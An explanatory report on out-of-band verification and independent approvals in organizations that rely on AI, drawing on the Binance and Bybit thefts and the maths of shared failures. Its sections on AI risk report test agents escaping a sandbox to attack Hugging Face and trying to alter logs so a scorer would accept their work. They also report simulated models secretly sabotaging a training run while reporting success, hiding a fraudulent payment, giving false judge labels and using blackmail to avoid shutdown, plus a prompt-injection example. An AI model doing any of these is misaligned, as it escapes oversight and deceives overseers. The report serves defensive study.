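# Out-of-band and low-tech verification for high-stakes decisions in organizations that run on AI

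## What is out-of-band verification?

Out-of-band verification means confirming a request or decision through a second channel that does not share the first channel's equipment, accounts or operators. A channel is any path by which a request, approval or report reaches a person, such as email, chat, a ticket in a work-tracking system, a phone or video call, a sheet of paper, or a conversation in person. For example, if a payments clerk receives an email asking the company to pay a supplier at a new account number, the clerk can verify the request out of band by phoning the supplier on the number in last year's contract before paying. The call is a useful check because a thief who has broken into the supplier's email usually does not control its phone as well.

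Banks, nuclear forces and election offices have long relied on checks of this sort. Companies that build AI systems also make decisions that are hard to undo, such as changing a model's training objective, releasing a model to the public, or copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model. The people responsible mostly learn of such decisions through email, chat, meeting summaries and approval software, and an outsider, an insider or the company's own AI systems could corrupt any of these.

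Many out-of-band checks are also low-tech, meaning that their last step relies on people, paper or physical objects instead of networked software. But a check can have one property without the other. A code sent by text message is out-of-band for a website, but it isn't low-tech because networked software delivers it. When two managers sign a printed request in ink, the check is low-tech, but it isn't out-of-band if the printout came from the same system that carried the request, because the managers are then confirming only what that system displayed.

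### The login code and the wider sense

The term "out-of-band" comes from telecommunications. Older telephone networks sent their control signals, the tones that told a switch where to route a call, over the same line and in the same frequency range as callers' voices. In the 1960s and 1970s, hobbyists known as phone phreaks made free long-distance calls by using devices called blue boxes to play the right tones into the line. Out-of-band signaling prevents this by sending control signals on a separate channel that callers cannot reach. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *out of band* more generally, as information that travels through a separate communications channel.

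In computer security, the phrase often refers more narrowly to confirming a login through a second channel, as when a bank texts a customer a code to type into its website. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current rules for this. The service generates a short random secret, typically six digits, and sends it over a "secondary channel" to a device the user has registered. The user types the code into the login page, which is the primary channel. The code works once and expires within ten minutes. Alternatively, the login page can show a code that the user types or scans into a phone app. In both versions, the code ties the two channels to one login attempt and shows that the person logging in controls the registered device.

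Temoshok and colleagues restrict the method in several ways. They bar email as the second channel, because a password alone may open a mailbox and an attacker can intercept or reroute messages on the way. They restrict codes sent over the public telephone network and advise services to check first for warning signs such as a recent change of SIM card. They have also dropped an older design in which the phone displayed a code beside an approve button and the user was supposed to compare it with the code on the login page. Attackers had learned to send repeated requests until the user approved one to make them stop. This is an example of approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less when they face many of them, nearly all harmless. The remaining designs still do not resist phishing, because a user deceived by a fake login page will type the code into it.

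The definition of out-of-band used for logins is too weak for an organization's decisions. Under these guidelines, a second channel can count as out-of-band even if it ends on the same device as the first, as long as the device does not leak information between them. A browser and an app on one phone can qualify, although whoever takes over the phone may control both channels. Temoshok and colleagues also exclude users who hand over a secret on purpose, and note that few technical controls can detect such collusion. A login code is not tied to anything the user requests after logging in.

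NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, uses the term more broadly. Its out-of-band channels include direct access to a machine without a network, network paths physically separate from those that carry everyday traffic, and non-electronic paths such as the US Postal Service. An attacker who has compromised the everyday channel does not automatically control these. NIST mainly has in mind using them to deliver passwords, encryption keys, backups, and software updates.

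Fraud investigators apply the same idea to decisions. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of business email compromise, in which criminals use hijacked email accounts to redirect payments. Reported exposed losses from this fraud came to about $55 billion between October 2013 and December 2023. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) recommends verifying any change in account information through a secondary channel. In organizations, out-of-band verification means confirming a decision through a second channel, such as a phone call, a courier or a face-to-face conversation.

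### Four questions about a request

A check can answer up to four separate questions, and people often credit a check with answers it never gave.

1. Who is asking?
2. Is that person entitled to ask?
3. Did the message arrive unaltered?
4. Is the action wise?

Security engineers call the first three authentication, authorization and integrity. The fourth is a matter of judgment.

A login code helps answer only the first question. According to Temoshok and colleagues, a successful login gives "reasonable risk-based assurance" that today's visitor is the same as the earlier one. It doesn't establish whether that visitor may order a large payment. To determine that, someone has to check an accurate list of who may order what.

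Even careful people can get the third question wrong. Suppose a supplier sends a genuine invoice and a criminal with access to the mail system changes the account number on the way. A clerk who phones the supplier and asks "did you send us an invoice?" will hear a truthful yes and pay the criminal. The clerk has to read the account number to the supplier. The same problem can arise later, when an approver sees one account number on the screen and the payment software uses another. Content binding addresses this by tying an approval to the exact action taken.

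The fourth question matters because a request can pass the other three and still be a disaster. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, describes the robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004. Criminals held one bank official's family hostage, kidnapped his supervisor's wife, and ordered both men to help them rob the bank. The next day the two men, who both held keys to the vault, went to work, waited until their colleagues had left, and let the robbers in. The robbers took £26.5 million. The officials were who they appeared to be and the bank had entrusted them with the keys, so only someone who knew why they were opening the vault could have known to stop them.

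### Four families of check

Most of the procedures that organizations use belong to one of four families.

- Two-person rule: an action needs two authorized people. Banks call this dual control or the four-eyes principle, and its software form, in which a system refuses an action until a second account approves it, is two-party authorization.
- Callback: the person who receives a request ends the incoming contact and calls the supposed requester on a number already on file. The number must not come from the request itself, as Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* warns the bank's customers, since a criminal will happily supply one.
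- In-person confirmation: the people and the document are in the same place and confirm the decision face to face. The FBI's page *Business Email Compromise* puts this ahead of a phone call as a way to verify a payment request, where it is possible.
- Air gap: a system has no network connection to the outside, so data crosses only when a person carries it. Even routine software updates then become manual work, as TechTarget's *Air gapping* explains: an administrator has to download each one elsewhere and install it by hand.

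Pedersen traces the two-person rule to businesses that wanted to protect financial assets and limit their liability, though films have tied it to missile crews turning keys together. According to NIST's catalogue of safeguards, the rule exists because no single accident, deception or breach of trust should be enough to cause serious and irreversible damage. NIST's glossary entry for *two-person control* requires each person to be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorized procedure, so the second person's presence alone is not enough.

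A callback or a meeting opens a new channel, but the two-person rule can be satisfied without one. If two people press "approve" on the same web page, both rely on that page to know what they are approving, so the second approval adds less protection than it seems to. An air gap requires a person to carry every transfer, which gives that person a chance to stop and check, but the gap confirms nothing by itself.

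### A request inside an AI-saturated organization

In an AI-saturated organization, AI systems write, summarize, route or act on most internal messages, code and records. AI developers probably come closest to this. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Tag, an assistant in the workplace chat service Slack that takes on tasks when someone types its name in a channel. In *Introducing Claude Tag*, Anthropic reports that tagging Claude is now one of the main ways its staff get things done, that the internal version of the assistant creates 65% of the product team's code, and that staff also use it to work through support tickets.

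Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, gives the same percentage for a different activity. According to Cat Wu, a head of product at Anthropic whom Nolan interviewed for Fortune, Claude Tag was "approving and incorporating" 65% of the code changes that the product team submitted. The difference matters because a human reviewer can still refuse code that AI writes, but an AI that approves code has taken over the reviewer's job. Nolan also reports that the tool can follow up on forgotten threads without a prompt, and that administrators can restrict which tools, information and memories it has in each channel. Neither account gives a figure for messages or records.

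In a hypothetical example, a company that trains AI models has leased space in a second data center. Its head of infrastructure wants to copy the newest model's weights there so that the new machines can serve customers. Company policy requires the head of security to approve any copy that leaves the main site. The request passes through a drafted email, a chat summary, a ticket and an approval button before the copy is made, and AI software handles each one.

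The head of infrastructure types one line to an email assistant. The assistant writes a full message, adding the name of the model to copy, the reason for copying it and the destination's network address. The head of infrastructure skims the draft and sends it. Real products work much like this. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) reproduces the activity log of an office email agent, in which a language model generated a message, the software paused for human approval, the human asked for a different event date, and the model began a new version. A language model also judged when to ask a human, and the software asked the same person who had started the task.

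Colleagues discuss the email in a chat channel. One engineer asks whether the new site has passed its security inspection, and nobody replies. The head of security, back from a day of meetings, reads the chat software's two-line summary of the thread: infrastructure needs sign-off this week, and the team is in favor. Such summaries are now common. According to an Anthropic customer case study, Slack chose Claude models to analyze the messages and files on its platform. Anthropic staff use Claude Tag to turn chat threads into finished documents.

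Next an AI agent opens a ticket, the record that operations staff act on. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools, often many in a row, without step-by-step instruction.) The agent fills in the fields from the chat thread and labels the job "routine replication". An operations engineer glances at the ticket and forwards it for approval. The approval system then shows the head of security the ticket, a low risk rating and an approval button. The head of security presses it, and a second agent runs the copy.

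| Step | Who looks | What the software shows | What that person does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted email | Head of infrastructure | A finished message with the destination address filled in | Where the assistant found the address, and whether the message that left matches the draft |
| Chat summary | Head of security | Two lines about a long discussion | The messages that the summary omits, including the engineer's question |
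| Ticket | Operations engineer | Completed fields and the label "routine replication" | Whether the fields match what the head of infrastructure asked for |
| Approval button | Head of security | The ticket and a low risk rating | The command that the second agent will run |

Many approval steps are weaker than this one. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a comparison of four AI coding tools, separates the question of whether the software holds the work back until a check has happened from the question of whether a person performs the check. Cursor, one of the tools, can approve low-risk code changes without a person, up to a risk level that the user sets. Elsewhere a person does approve, but the approval holds back a code change only if someone has switched on required approvals, a setting that is off by default as far as the researchers could infer. The weight-copy request does wait for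 a person's approval, but that person can go only by what is on the screen.

The head of security is therefore badly placed to answer any of the four questions. The ticket bears the name of the head of infrastructure, but a hijacked account, or an agent acting without instructions, could have produced an identical one. Whether the head of infrastructure is entitled to ask depends on a policy that the approval system itself looks up. The destination address has passed from an email assistant to a chat thread to an agent, and the head of security has no original to compare it with. Whether the copy is wise is also unclear, because nobody has confirmed that the new site passed its inspection, and the head of security never opened the thread where the engineer asked about it.

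## How can an organization's digital channels be compromised?

The head of security's screen would have looked about the same before approving the weight copy whether the information was genuine or came from a compromised channel. There are four main sources of compromise, and in each a different part of the situation stays normal.

| Source of compromise | What still looks normal | What is wrong |
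|---|---|---|
| An outsider impersonating a person | A familiar name, voice or face with a plausible request | Someone else is on the other end |
| An outsider inside the systems | Messages and commands from colleagues' real accounts and computers | A stranger controls them |
| A malicious or coerced insider | The right person, using the right account and following the usual procedure | The person's reasons |
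| The organization's own AI systems | A tidy summary, a complete record, a job that finished without errors | The record does not match what happened, or the advice serves some other aim |

One source of compromise often leads to another. A criminal who poses as a recruiter may get into a company's systems and then use the company's own AI tools to extend the attack. This happened at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026.

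### Impersonation

AI software can now clone a person's voice, and listeners often fail to notice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Barrington and colleagues cloned voices with a commercial system. Participants judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

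*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) reports a similar result from a December 2025 experiment in which 47 native English speakers from the United States each judged 20 recordings. They were right 60% of the time, although their average confidence was 71.5%. They did best on authentic speech and worst on synthetic speech, so their mistakes tended to favor an impostor.

Listeners did even worse on scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 participants each heard 16 clips and classified six correctly on average, or 37.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 2 to 14. With so few participants, the result is better evidence that people could not tell the difference than that they were reliably wrong. About 41% of participants had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programs.

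Knowing the speaker may not help much either. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, many of which found accuracy between 60% and 80%. In one, researchers cloned the voice of a professor the participants knew, and participants recognized the clone as fake in only 37% of cases. Native speakers did better in their own language, but a background in computing made no difference. One experiment found that training sessions improved detection, but a large online experiment in English and Mandarin, in which listeners spotted 73% of the fakes, found that hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly.

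Even a 73% detection rate is poor protection, because an attacker can call more than one employee. If each employee independently had a 73% chance of catching a cloned voice, an attacker who called three of them would fool at least one about 61% of the time. Participants in these experiments also know that some voices may be fake, while a payments clerk usually has no such warning.

These experiments tested voices, so they do not show how well people recognize a cloned face on a live video call. Criminals have already used a fake video meeting to defraud the engineering firm Arup. Impostors can also hire real people instead of faking a face. According to Indicator's *I got inside a North Korean hiring scam*, North Korean hackers recruited freelancers in the Philippines, Nigeria, Colombia and Bangladesh to interview job candidates on video. The freelancers did not know whom they were working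 for. Candidates who looked carefully for signs of a fake would have found none, because the interviewers were real people offering a fake job.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance's initial report, published on November 3, traces the theft back to June.

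That month an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets, the systems that store and move cryptocurrency, used a search engine to look for a developer tool. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the hackers had tampered with a copy of the tool and advertised it so that it appeared above the real one. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were.

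Their next target was another engineer, who was looking for a new job. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), a supposed project director at a nonexistent company messaged the engineer on a recruitment platform in September. After several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the interviewers asked the engineer to download a coding test that contained malware.

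On October 20 the hackers used this second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers. One of these developers was the engineer they had targeted in June. Nine days later they used that engineer's stolen credentials on the other developer's computer to run a malicious script against the service that authorizes transfers out of Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets. They then took bitcoin and other currencies.

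At each stage the victims saw something ordinary: a search result, a recruiter, a coding test, and finally a command sent with valid credentials from a wallet developer's own computer. Fake screens can also make an attack look ordinary. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that when thieves took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, an altered interface made the transaction look legitimate.

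An internal alert about large transfers finally prompted Binance to investigate. It suspended withdrawals, but that could not stop every unauthorized transfer. Staff had to build new procedures for revoking the hackers' authorizations during the theft, and the last transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance and others froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, and Binance has said it is repaying customers.

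Neither AsiaOne nor Constantin explains what the hackers did with the AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues that the tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed AI. Nairametrics' *Binance founder reveals how North Korean hackers steal from crypto exchanges* (2025) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, publicly described fake interviews with malicious "sample code" in September 2025, more than a year before the theft.

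Segal also points out that an employee who suspects a job interview was a trap has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to having looked for another job. Segal had no information on whether this happened at Binance. Segal suggests that companies take the inexpensive step of announcing in advance that they won't punish anyone who reports running something unsafe while job hunting.

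### Insiders

A malicious or coerced insider leaves the fewest signs, because the account, voice and authority are all real. If a colleague had phoned either of the two Northern Bank officials to confirm their visit to the vault, the real official would have answered and confirmed it.

Attackers also try to place or bribe insiders, whose logins are genuine. Zhao's warning covered both bribery and hackers who apply for jobs in development, security and finance. In 2025 the exchange Kraken interviewed one such applicant and caught the deception. McGrath (2025), in *A North Korean agent applied for a job*, reports that the hiring team noticed almost immediately that something was wrong, and that a simple question about Halloween tripped the applicant up.

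### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, so OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards it uses in its commercial products. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also took part. Both ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

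According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, the agents reached the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. They ran their own commands on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network and its internal messaging platform. Access to a messaging platform matters for verification because staff may be using the same platform to coordinate their response. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

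The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Starting in late June, they gained administrator control of an internal service that supplies software to research machines. On July 19, they took control of a cluster of machines and gained access to tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. Agents had also replaced the contents of a trusted software package but kept its name, so anyone who looked it up by name would have seen nothing unusual. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the altered package and reported no impact on customer data or products.

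OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and discovered that the agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after the service had crashed, responders found that someone had taken it over. They shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, before the leaders of its incident response understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that OpenAI brought in, later identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

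Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion on its systems, when software that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged it. Staff contained the break-in. On July 16 the company announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

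OpenAI staff investigating a July 19 alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials after its own investigation. From their separate records, the two companies could now see that they were looking at the same incident. OpenAI went public about it on July 21, eight days after the intrusion ended. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that this was five days after Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained the intrusion.

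METR and Redwood Research found that the agents also tried hard to alter the logs of their own actions, so that the test's automated scorer would accept their answers as honestly earned. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors relied on, and that it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers.

### Misleading summaries and records

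A corrupted summary or record can be much harder to spot than a break-in. Outsiders can cause this corruption by hiding instructions in a document that an AI assistant will read, a technique called prompt injection. The South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a column on the Binance theft, gives the example of an assistant summarizing a client's document that contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The assistant follows the instruction, and the employee who asked for the summary sees only an ordinary summary. Lee does not report an actual case of this.

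An AI system can also mislead people without an attacker. Most of the detailed evidence comes from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models from six companies in fictional workplaces with realistic files, messages and colleagues, and searched for scenarios in which the models misbehaved.

In one scenario, a fictional company's team planned to change how it trained a model in order to remove certain internal patterns. The AI agent that ran the team's experiments objected, but the project lead overruled it. In one run, the agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoned that canceling the job would alert the team and that it had to "intervene subtly". It replaced the file that defined the change with one filled with zeros. The training job ran for three hours and produced normal logs, but it made none of the intended changes. Gemini then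 posted a summary that reported success and did not mention the replaced file.

The project lead found out by asking whether the run had used the approved file and whether the summary had left out any changes. Gemini admitted what it had done and added that the questions had left it "no room to lie by omission". A manager who had read only the summary would have released the model believing that the change was in it. Because the admission came from the same agent that had hidden the change, it would be risky to rely on such candor.

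In a second scenario, the AI slanted a record for the dishonest founder of a startup that was closing down. He had paid himself $35,000, and an investor asked why the remaining money looked low. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drafted a friendly reply that attributed the low balance to ordinary closing costs and did not mention the payment. At the founder's request, it later replaced the payment in the company's spreadsheet with a vague reserve. It refused when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. The investor would have seen a reasonable explanation that matched the spreadsheet, because the same assistant had written one and altered the other.

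The third scenario tested AI models as judges, which developers use to read transcripts of other models and label their behavior. These labels can determine what goes into training. Lynch and colleagues gave the judges transcripts in which a model had refused an operator's instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When told instead that the wrong label would be used to discourage refusals, it gave that label in 16.7% of calls. In some cases the model acknowledged the refusal in its written reasoning but still gave the false label to protect behavior it considered right.

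| Simulated behavior | Size of test | Highest rate | Models that rarely or never did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly changing a training run | 20 runs for each of 12 models | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | Ten models, none in 200 runs |
| Altering company records that could expose fraud | 20 runs for each of 13 models | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none |
| Giving a false label to protect another model's behavior | 90 calls for each model | Claude Mythos Preview, 85.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.1% |

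The table should not be read as a ranking, because Lynch and colleagues developed the scenarios by testing them repeatedly on a few models, and the label test used refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to care about. When the instructions defined compliance more strictly, Claude Mythos Preview's rate of false labels fell to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to give a label at all.

### Manipulation of staff

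An AI system that can persuade or pressure a person with the authority to act doesn't need to alter any record. At least one agent has tried this in a real case. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, after the volunteer rejected its proposed code change. The agent was trying to force a reversal.

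That agent worked in public and against someone outside its own organization. Evidence about manipulation of an organization's own staff comes from simulations. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, some models blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down, though the company has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behavior. In the 2026 simulations, models coached people to disclose confidential information. In some runs of the startup scenario, after the founder had told GPT-5.5 to stop, it wrote to investors from his laptop and warned them not to trust his figures.

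Manipulated staff look the same to colleagues as staff who made up their own minds. Suppose an AI assistant persuades the head of security to approve a new data center as safe by giving a one-sided account of its inspection. A colleague who calls to confirm the approval will reach the right person, who will sincerely confirm it. To find out whether the approval was wise, the colleague also has to ask what it was based on and check that against a source the assistant did not write.

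### How often do AI systems do this?

Apart from developers' own risk ratings, most of the evidence on frequency comes from tests, and it suggests that models in commercial use rarely sabotage their users' work. Ten of the twelve models in the training scenario never changed the run in secret, even though researchers had designed the scenario to provoke them. If those ten models shared a single underlying rate, 200 clean runs would make a rate above about 1.5% unlikely. The rate is probably much lower in ordinary work, without such provocation. However, all but two of the twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and several Claude models, intervened openly in at least a quarter of their runs, putting the job on hold or changing its files without permission but telling the team.

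OpenAI's tests after the July incident suggest the same conclusion. When OpenAI reran its cybersecurity test with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell more than a hundredfold in preliminary experiments. In its products, a second model can also review risky actions before they run, and OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked.

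This is only partly reassuring. OpenAI was testing its own models, and a hundredfold relative drop doesn't show how often a company's agents will misbehave. If those agents carry out 10,000 consequential tasks a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 still means about one failure a day. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test, though the evidence is unclear. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its sabotage more often than the other models did, but it also wrote most often that it might be in a test.

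AI developers have another reason for caution, because their staff work with models that customers never see. OpenAI acknowledges that research workloads often run without the safeguards it applies to its products, and the model behind most of the July intrusion was an internal prototype. The people who decide whether to copy weights, change a training objective or release a model may therefore depend on AI systems that are less tested and less restricted than those sold to customers.

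## When is a second check independent of the first?

When people worry that a request might be corrupt, they often ask one more person to approve it. How much this helps depends on what that person relies on. A second approver who reads the same screen as the first adds little protection.

### What does another approver add?

Suppose an approver misses a bad request with probability p. If two approvers make mistakes independently, both miss it with probability p². With p = 0.05, a bad request gets past one approver one time in 20 and past both one time in 400.

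Approvers rarely make mistakes independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or attack defeats several safeguards at once, such as when a flood stops a power plant's main pump and the backup beside it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for groups of components that are likely to fail together, usually because they have the same purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings. In the NRC's experience, such failures often account for a substantial part of the risk when something in a plant is defective.

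The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta factor model. According to *Beta Factor Model*, a guide from the engineering software company PTC, the model assumes that when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails. A share β (beta) of each component's failures comes from that cause, and the rest arise in that component alone.

For two approvers, the model splits p into two parts. With probability βp, something misleads both of them. With probability (1 − β)p, an approver makes a separate mistake. Both approvers miss the request if the shared cause occurs or if each makes a separate mistake, so the probability is roughly:

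βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the shared cause contributes 0.01 and the separate mistakes contribute 0.04², or 0.0016. The total is 0.0116, more than four times the 0.0025 we would get if the two checks were independent.

| Approvers | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 (1 in 20) | 0.05 (1 in 20) |
| 2 | 0.0025 (1 in 400) | 0.0116 (1 in 86) |
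| 3 | 0.000125 (1 in 8,000) | 0.0101 (1 in 99) |
| 4 | 0.00000625 (1 in 160,000) | 0.0100 (1 in 100) |

A third approver barely helps, because extra people reduce only the second term, while the first, βp, stays at 0.01. Reducing what the approvers share works better. If β falls from 0.2 to 0.05, two approvers together miss about 0.0048 of bad requests, less than half of what a hundred approvers would miss with β at 0.2.

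The values 0.05 and 0.2 are illustrative, and the model was designed for accidents, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for a shared cause of failure. Once the attacker controls something that every approver depends on, β is effectively close to 1, and the approval process is about as secure as that shared dependency was.

### What do two checks commonly share?

| Shared item | How one compromise can defeat both checks |
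|---|---|
| Device | An approver reads the request on a laptop and takes the confirming call on the same laptop |
| Identity provider, the service that logs staff in to their other software | Whoever controls it can log in as both approvers |
| Directory of phone numbers | An attacker who edits an entry will receive the callback |
| AI summarizer | Both approvers read a summary with the same omission |
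| Manager | Both approvers report to the person who wants the request to go through |
| Briefing document | Both approvers rely on the same false statement, even if they discuss it face to face |

Approvers who seem separate can share a dependency that is easy to overlook. Two people in different countries with different laptops may still log in through one identity provider. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026), in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, warn that shared administrator credentials or recovery secrets can turn services that look separate into a single point of failure. They add that a group of signers can endorse the same malicious request if they all trust one compromised approval service.

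Internal AI tools, like the one the Binance hackers used, are a newer item on the list. A tool that can reach many employees' computers connects those computers, even if the employees never work together.

Separate equipment doesn't help with the last two rows of the table. Two approvers who want to please the same manager, or who are both tired, can make the same mistake even on secure machines.

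### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Several people had approved the transaction, as Bybit's rules required, but they all relied on the same web page.

Bybit kept much of its customers' ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a cold wallet, which is meant to stay offline. From time to time it moved some to a hot wallet, which is connected to the internet and pays out withdrawals. A program on the Ethereum network controlled the cold wallet and released funds only after at least three authorized people had signed. Bybit's executives proposed and signed these transfers through Safe{Wallet}, a web application from another company, Safe.

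The thieves, whom the FBI identified as North Korean hackers, first attacked Safe. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports the findings of Safe and the security firm Mandiant. On February 4, a Safe developer, one of very few employees with high-level access, downloaded a software project that appeared to be a stock-investing simulator, probably after being tricked. The download compromised the developer's computer, and the hackers stole session tokens, the temporary credentials that keep a user logged in, to get around Safe's multi-factor login.

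On February 19, according to *RiskTagger* (2025), the hackers changed the code that Safe's web page ran in users' browsers. The new code did nothing unusual for other customers. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what it did when one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer:

1. It saved a copy of the real transfer.
2. It replaced the transfer's details with the hackers' own transaction and sent that to the signer's wallet for signature.
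3. After the signer had approved, it put the real details back beside the signature, so that the next signer would also see an ordinary transfer.

On the evening of February 21, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve a routine transfer to the hot wallet. Zhou, who was at home in Singapore, followed a link and approved the transfer. His screen showed the correct destination address and a genuine Safe web address, according to Schneier's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (2025). Thirty minutes later, Bybit's chief financial officer phoned him and said, "All of the ethereum is gone," according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025).

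The transaction the executives actually signed moved no money. It made the wallet run a program written by the hackers as if it were the wallet's own code. The program's one function was named "transfer", imitating a common instruction for moving tokens, but it overwrote the record of which code the wallet should run. The hackers could then empty the wallet without any more signatures. According to Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, the hackers' code disappeared from Safe's site two minutes after the attack.

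The signers had a second source of information. Xataka On's *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery* reports that Zhou signed with a Ledger, a small device that holds the signing key apart from the computer. Safe's web page had no control over the device's screen. But the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details there, as Communications of the ACM reports, and they might not have understood the details anyway. Rivas and colleagues compared how the real and altered transactions would look in a typical wallet. Both consisted mostly of long strings of characters that a person can't read. The most important difference was the operation type, a single digit that had changed from 0 to 1. This change might not have alarmed even a careful signer, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type on January 14.

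Reviews of the individual parts found little wrong. Bybit announced that two outside forensic firms had found no sign that its own infrastructure was compromised. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's source code or in its smart contracts, the programs that run on the Ethereum network. According to *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), auditors had examined the wallet's contract but not the interface that people used to approve transactions. Bybit also had AI software that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but Oded Vanunu, a security researcher at Check Point, told Communications of the ACM that such systems may detect nothing abnormal when an attacker gains access by deception.

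The fraud worked as soon as the hackers controlled the page all three executives were using. A fourth or fifth signer using that page would have seen the same harmless-looking transfer. If the three checks had been independent, each with a 5% chance of missing the fraud, it would have succeeded about once in 8,000 attempts.

Rivas and colleagues suggest several changes that would have made the checks less dependent on each other. Bybit could have used a simpler wallet program that could only move money, which would have made every request short enough to read. Its signers could have used devices that display requests in readable form. Bybit could also have run its own service to compare each proposed transaction with a fixed policy. Signatures sent to Safe were effectively public, so the service could have seen them without relying on the web page.

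### Content binding

The Bybit theft shows that content binding, which ties an approval to the exact action taken, requires two links. The first ensures that the system carries out only what the approver signed. Bybit had this link, because each signature was valid only for the hackers' transaction. The second ensures that what the approver sees matches what they sign, and the hackers broke it.

The second link is often weak in ordinary use as well. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) argues that the signing screens of cryptocurrency wallets give users so little information about what a request means that they unknowingly approve malicious programs or grant excessive permissions.

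European Union payment rules require a form of content binding called dynamic linking. When a customer approves an online payment, the authentication code must be specific to the amount and the payee. The code becomes invalid if either changes, so a thief can't use a code for a €500 payment to a plumber to send €50,000 to another account.

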